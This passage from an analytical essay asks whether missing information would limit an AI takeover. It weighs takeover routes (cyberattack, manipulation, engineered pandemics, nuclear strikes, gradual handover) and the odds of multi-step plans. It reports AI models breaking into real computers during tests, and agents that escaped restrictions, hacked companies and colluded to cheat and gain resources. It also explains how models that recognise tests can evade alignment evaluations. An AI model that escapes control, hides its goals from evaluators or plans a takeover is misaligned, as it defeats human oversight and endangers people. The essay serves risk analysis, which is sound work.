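| Takeover through manipulation | how particular people will react | partly, by talking to them | yes, if someone reports it | often, until someone reports it | somewhat |
| Cyberattack | weaknesses in the target's systems | often | seldom | often | a little for break-ins, more for a single crippling blow |
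| Gradual loss of human control | how to do people's work well | yes, on the job | yes, but few would object | yes | hardly at all |

### Five steps at 80 percent

Small doubts add up quickly in a plan that has to work the first time. Suppose a plan has five necessary steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. If the AI can repeat any failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 4 percent of the time. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.96^5, or 82 percent.

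A second attempt is worth less if failures attract attention. The last column of this table assumes that half of all failed attempts alert someone who stops the plan.

| Chance that an attempt at a step succeeds | No retries | One retry per step | One retry, but half of failures end the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 82% | 53% |
| 95% | 77% | 99% | 88% |
| 99% | 95% | 99.95% | 98% |

If a step in a plan has only an 80 percent chance of success, it matters why, because an AI that could raise each step to 99 percent would hardly need retries. A superintelligence could raise the figure by thinking more carefully if the doubt is about errors in the planning, but if nobody has ever tried anything similar, more thought may not remove the doubt, and the AI would need a test. These limits most weaken secret, one-shot plans, because secrecy rules out many of the tests that would make each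 step more reliable, and a plan with only one chance can't recover when a step fails.

The same arithmetic can make almost any plan look unlikely to succeed. Someone could divide a commute into 20 steps, give each a 95 percent chance of success, and conclude that commuters arrive only 36 percent of the time. Most of them arrive, because the steps are more reliable than that and a driver who finds one road blocked takes another. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A superintelligence could also change its plan along the way and would presumably prefer plans with few uncertain steps.

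### A weapon nobody has tested

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that secretly spreads microscopic factories across the world, which all begin producing weapons at a preset time. The journalist Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, doubts this scenario. He isn't sure such machines are physically possible, and he expects that turning a blueprint into a working product would take years of trial and error and very expensive equipment. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb. Lee adds that the AI would need a lot of human help, and that people won't want to help unless they understand what they are doing and why.

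When Lee raised the problem in an interview, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer might avoid much of the testing. One structure may work only if some physical quantity has exactly the right value, but a better designer would look for another that works across a wide range of values, like toy bricks that click into place without measuring.

The first atomic bombs partly support both men. American scientists tested their complicated plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. They trusted the simpler uranium design enough to skip a full test before the attack on Hiroshima. But their confidence was based on years of laboratory measurements, and producing the material took an enormous industrial effort. The project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were building, which counts against Lee's point about willing helpers. It was also too large to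 hide completely, and Soviet spies were reporting on it long before the bombs were ready.

Even a design with generous safety margins can fail. Engineers designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State to withstand much stronger winds than the one that destroyed it in 1940, four months after it opened. They had calculated the steady push of the wind but had not realised that the deck would start to twist. A superintelligence might well have foreseen the twisting, because aircraft designers already knew of a similar effect in wings. It would have fewer such precedents for a technology unlike anything yet built.

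### A nuclear strike that must find everything

A disarming strike is one of the worst plans an attacker with limited information could choose, because it has to find nearly every missile submarine at once. The attacker couldn't rehearse it either, since any realistic practice run would look like the start of a war.

An attacker that tried to prevent anyone from ordering retaliation, rather than find the submarines, would still lack facts it needed. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe, with instructions for the commander to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. An AI could study everything a prime minister had said and still be unsure what instructions the letter contained.

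These obstacles matter to an attacker who wants to survive the war. An AI that only wanted a nuclear war to happen would have to manipulate a government into starting one through deception, but it would not have to find any submarines. It would also risk losing the power stations and data centres it runs on.

### Pandemics and laboratory skill

Deliberately causing a pandemic takes practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether AI can supply that skill. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled the skills needed to build a virus. All of them could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could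 also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

The AI made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Those with AI did somewhat better at parts of the work. For example, 69 percent learned to keep cells alive in a dish, compared with 55 percent of the others. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions.

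The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, and they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their best estimate from pooling all the tasks was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

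AI seems to help novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. We would expect this contrast if missing information limits how much AI can help. Published knowledge is enough to solve many written problems, but a beginner can't tell from it alone whether the cells in front of them look healthy.

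The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial does not show that later models are equally unhelpful. In an October 2026 message reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". The trial also provides little evidence about experts. Novices often can't tell when an AI has given them a wrong answer, but a trained biologist might notice the mistake and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, they gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

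A superintelligence might get past the skill problem by working with trained people or laboratory robots, but it would still have to know how the pathogen behaves in humans. Doctors have recorded a good deal about the pathogens that caused past outbreaks, but nobody has such records for a new one. Results from cells and animals are an unreliable guide to people, as the failure rate of new drugs shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

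Limits on information offer much better protection against extinction than against a pandemic that kills millions of people. Such a pandemic would not have to go exactly as its designer intended, but a plan to kill everyone would have to account for isolated communities, new vaccines, and changes in how people behave once they are frightened.

### Break-ins and blackouts

Cyberattacks suit an AI with incomplete information. An attacker can often obtain a copy of the target's software and look for weaknesses in private. The attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, and trying again takes almost no resources. As the attacks on encryption showed, an AI can sometimes find a weakness by studying published research alone.

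AI systems have already broken into real computers without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models did so during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models got in despite being wrong about something as basic as whether they were in a simulation.

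*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a longer series of incidents at OpenAI. By its account, agents began to escape their restrictions in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Each time a group was wiped out, another eventually started, so no single attempt had to succeed. The public heard nothing from OpenAI until the end of July.

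Getting into a network is far from enough to cause a global catastrophe. To bring down a country's electricity for months, an attacker would need to know how thousands of machines and their operators would respond when many parts failed together. Much of that is undocumented, and the attacker can't rehearse the attack on the real grid. Hackers who attacked three Ukrainian power companies in December 2015 had spent months inside their networks. They cut off about 225,000 customers, but the companies restored power within hours, partly by sending workers to operate the switches by hand. A superintelligence could plan for that response, but it would learn about some of its victims' other responses only during the attack.

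### Winning over the right people

A takeover through manipulation needs many people, including some particular ones, to do what the AI wants. AI can already out-argue champion debaters, but most of the effect on opinions disappears within months. Support would have to last at least until the takeover is complete, including when obeying is dangerous.

The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows how badly planners can misjudge whether their orders will be obeyed. The plotters included the heads of the Soviet army, the police and the KGB, who had more information about Soviet soldiers and officials than any outsider could have. Yet an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. The plotters could not have predicted the refusal by asking the men beforehand, because asking would have exposed the plot and the men may not have known what they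 would do.

Chaos in the brain might prevent an AI from simulating people accurately, so AI Impacts doubts that an AI could use simulations to manipulate people or to make some kinds of threat. In one example, an AI threatens to create many copies of its victim and torture them all unless the victim obeys. The victim gives in because they can't be sure they aren't a copy. Carrying out the threat would require copies good enough to mistake themselves for the original, which the AI might be unable to make. However, the victim can't check whether the AI has the copies, so a bluff might work just as well.

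Most ways of getting people to cooperate don't require a theory of their neurons. An AI with money can pay people and expect many to accept. It can begin with harmless requests and use the responses to decide whom to trust with larger ones. Every person it approaches adds to the risk that someone will report it to the authorities, but a plan that needs many ordinary helpers is much less likely to fail for lack of information than one that needs a specific general to change sides.

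### Handing over control a little at a time

In a gradual loss of control, people give AI systems more and more work and decisions until they can no longer take them back. This doesn't require a secret plan, and may not require any plan. A company might let an AI handle its invoices, then its contracts, then its hiring. At each stage, managers see the results, correct mistakes and supply whatever data the AI lacks. The AI never has to predict where the process will end. Anthropic estimates, as Mowshowitz mentions, that Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks.

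Lee expects many AIs with different strengths, which would keep power widely spread. He argues that knowledge of French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, and that much of what rocket companies know is in private databases and employees' heads. Armies and arms manufacturers, he adds, are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised socialists for thinking that clever officials could plan a whole economy, arguing that the necessary knowledge was scattered among millions of people. Lee compares people who fear a single all-powerful AI to those socialists.

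This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one outsider. It is less reassuring about gradual loss of control, because Lee also expects each company to adapt by building or buying an AI that knows its business. Companies would then be giving AI systems this knowledge voluntarily. If most of those systems were versions of a few models, with similar goals and errors, the thousands of companies using them might not be independent safeguards.

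Information limits could slow the process at the top of organisations, where decisions take years to show results. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for such decisions because nobody can predict that far ahead in detail. They point to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. On this view, a human executive with good AI advisers could compete with an AI executive. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, noting that the Swedish pattern could also arise because leaders need other qualities, such as charisma, and that working out good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world is difficult. Chaos may make a superintelligence's advantage smaller than people expect without bringing it close to zero.

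Even a careful observer may find it hard to tell how far the handover has gone. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had seen that evidence, but much of it still had several plausible interpretations.

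### Does the argument prove too much?

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, humanity will lose control and probably die out. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the first premise of their book is that such an AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Their claim doesn't depend on a particular plan. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, where a person can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the program will make. They also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed, when the first Spanish ships appeared, what the guns would do.

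Lee answers that in chess both players see everything and the rules never change, so more computing power always helps. In war and business, plans go wrong because people discover facts they didn't know when planning. A review in Lawfare treats it as an open question whether a hostile AI would succeed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nobody could test the stories behind the case for AI doom. Nobody can apply the four questions to a plan that hasn't been described, either, although an AI with a real plan would have to answer them.

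A common objection to Lee's side, and to the argument from chaos, is that humans also lack information, yet they dominate every other large animal on Earth. Gorillas, for example, survive largely because people choose to protect them. If missing information prevented a more intelligent species from overpowering a less intelligent one, humans would not have become dominant.

The usual reply is that humans gained their position slowly. They spread across the world over tens of thousands of years, and each generation kept the tools and methods that had worked for the last. Many hunts, crops and boats failed. Humans didn't need a secret plan that worked the first time, so their dominance is evidence that a more capable species can win by trial and error, but not that it can win quickly.

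The conquest of the Aztecs in only about two years is weaker support for Yudkowsky and Soares than it seems, because the Spanish arrived with weapons that Europeans had developed over generations of war, and they had tens of thousands of local allies. Smallpox, which nobody had planned, killed a large part of the Aztec population. Even so, the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses in the summer of 1520. They lost partly because he was able to return the next year with a larger army and take the city.

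A superintelligence would start with the results of human trial and error rather than having to repeat it all, and it could run many experiments in software in an afternoon. The reply therefore gives no reason to expect a takeover to last thousands of years. It suggests that the AI would first have to spend time learning and building, and that this period would be longest for plans that depend on new physical technology.

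### What the defenders can't see

The time a superintelligence needs to learn protects people only if they notice what is going on, and they have poor information too. AI companies, for example, can't directly observe whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. They have to infer its goals from its behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

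Suppose overseers think there is a 5 percent chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals. A harmless model would pass their tests 99 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that usually recognises tests would pass 95 percent of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 5 to 4.8 percent. More tests of the same kind would add little, because a dangerous model would probably recognise those too.

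METR raised this kind of doubt about Anthropic's methods in 2026. In March, METR (2026) questioned how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, since its models may know when they are being tested. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then examined the company's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, but they had less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

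The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples found only in that version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that its models may be better at acting covertly, and more aware of tests, than it believes.

The problem extends beyond one company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses models' awareness of being tested as a difficulty for the company's evaluations.

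People can have data and still miss what is in it. When Anthropic first looked for break-ins by its models, it searched about 141,000 records of their work and found three. It had overlooked another set of records containing a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which it didn't find until August. The company then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

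Defenders have some advantages that a navy hunting submarines lacks. They can record nearly everything a model does on their computers, run the same model a thousand times in slightly different situations, and study its internal workings. They can also hide information from it. An AI planning a single decisive move would have to be sure that its opportunity was real and not a test, and the break-ins by Claude show that a model can be wrong about this. But an AI that mistakes the real world for a test can also do harm, and one that gains influence gradually may never have to take that risk.
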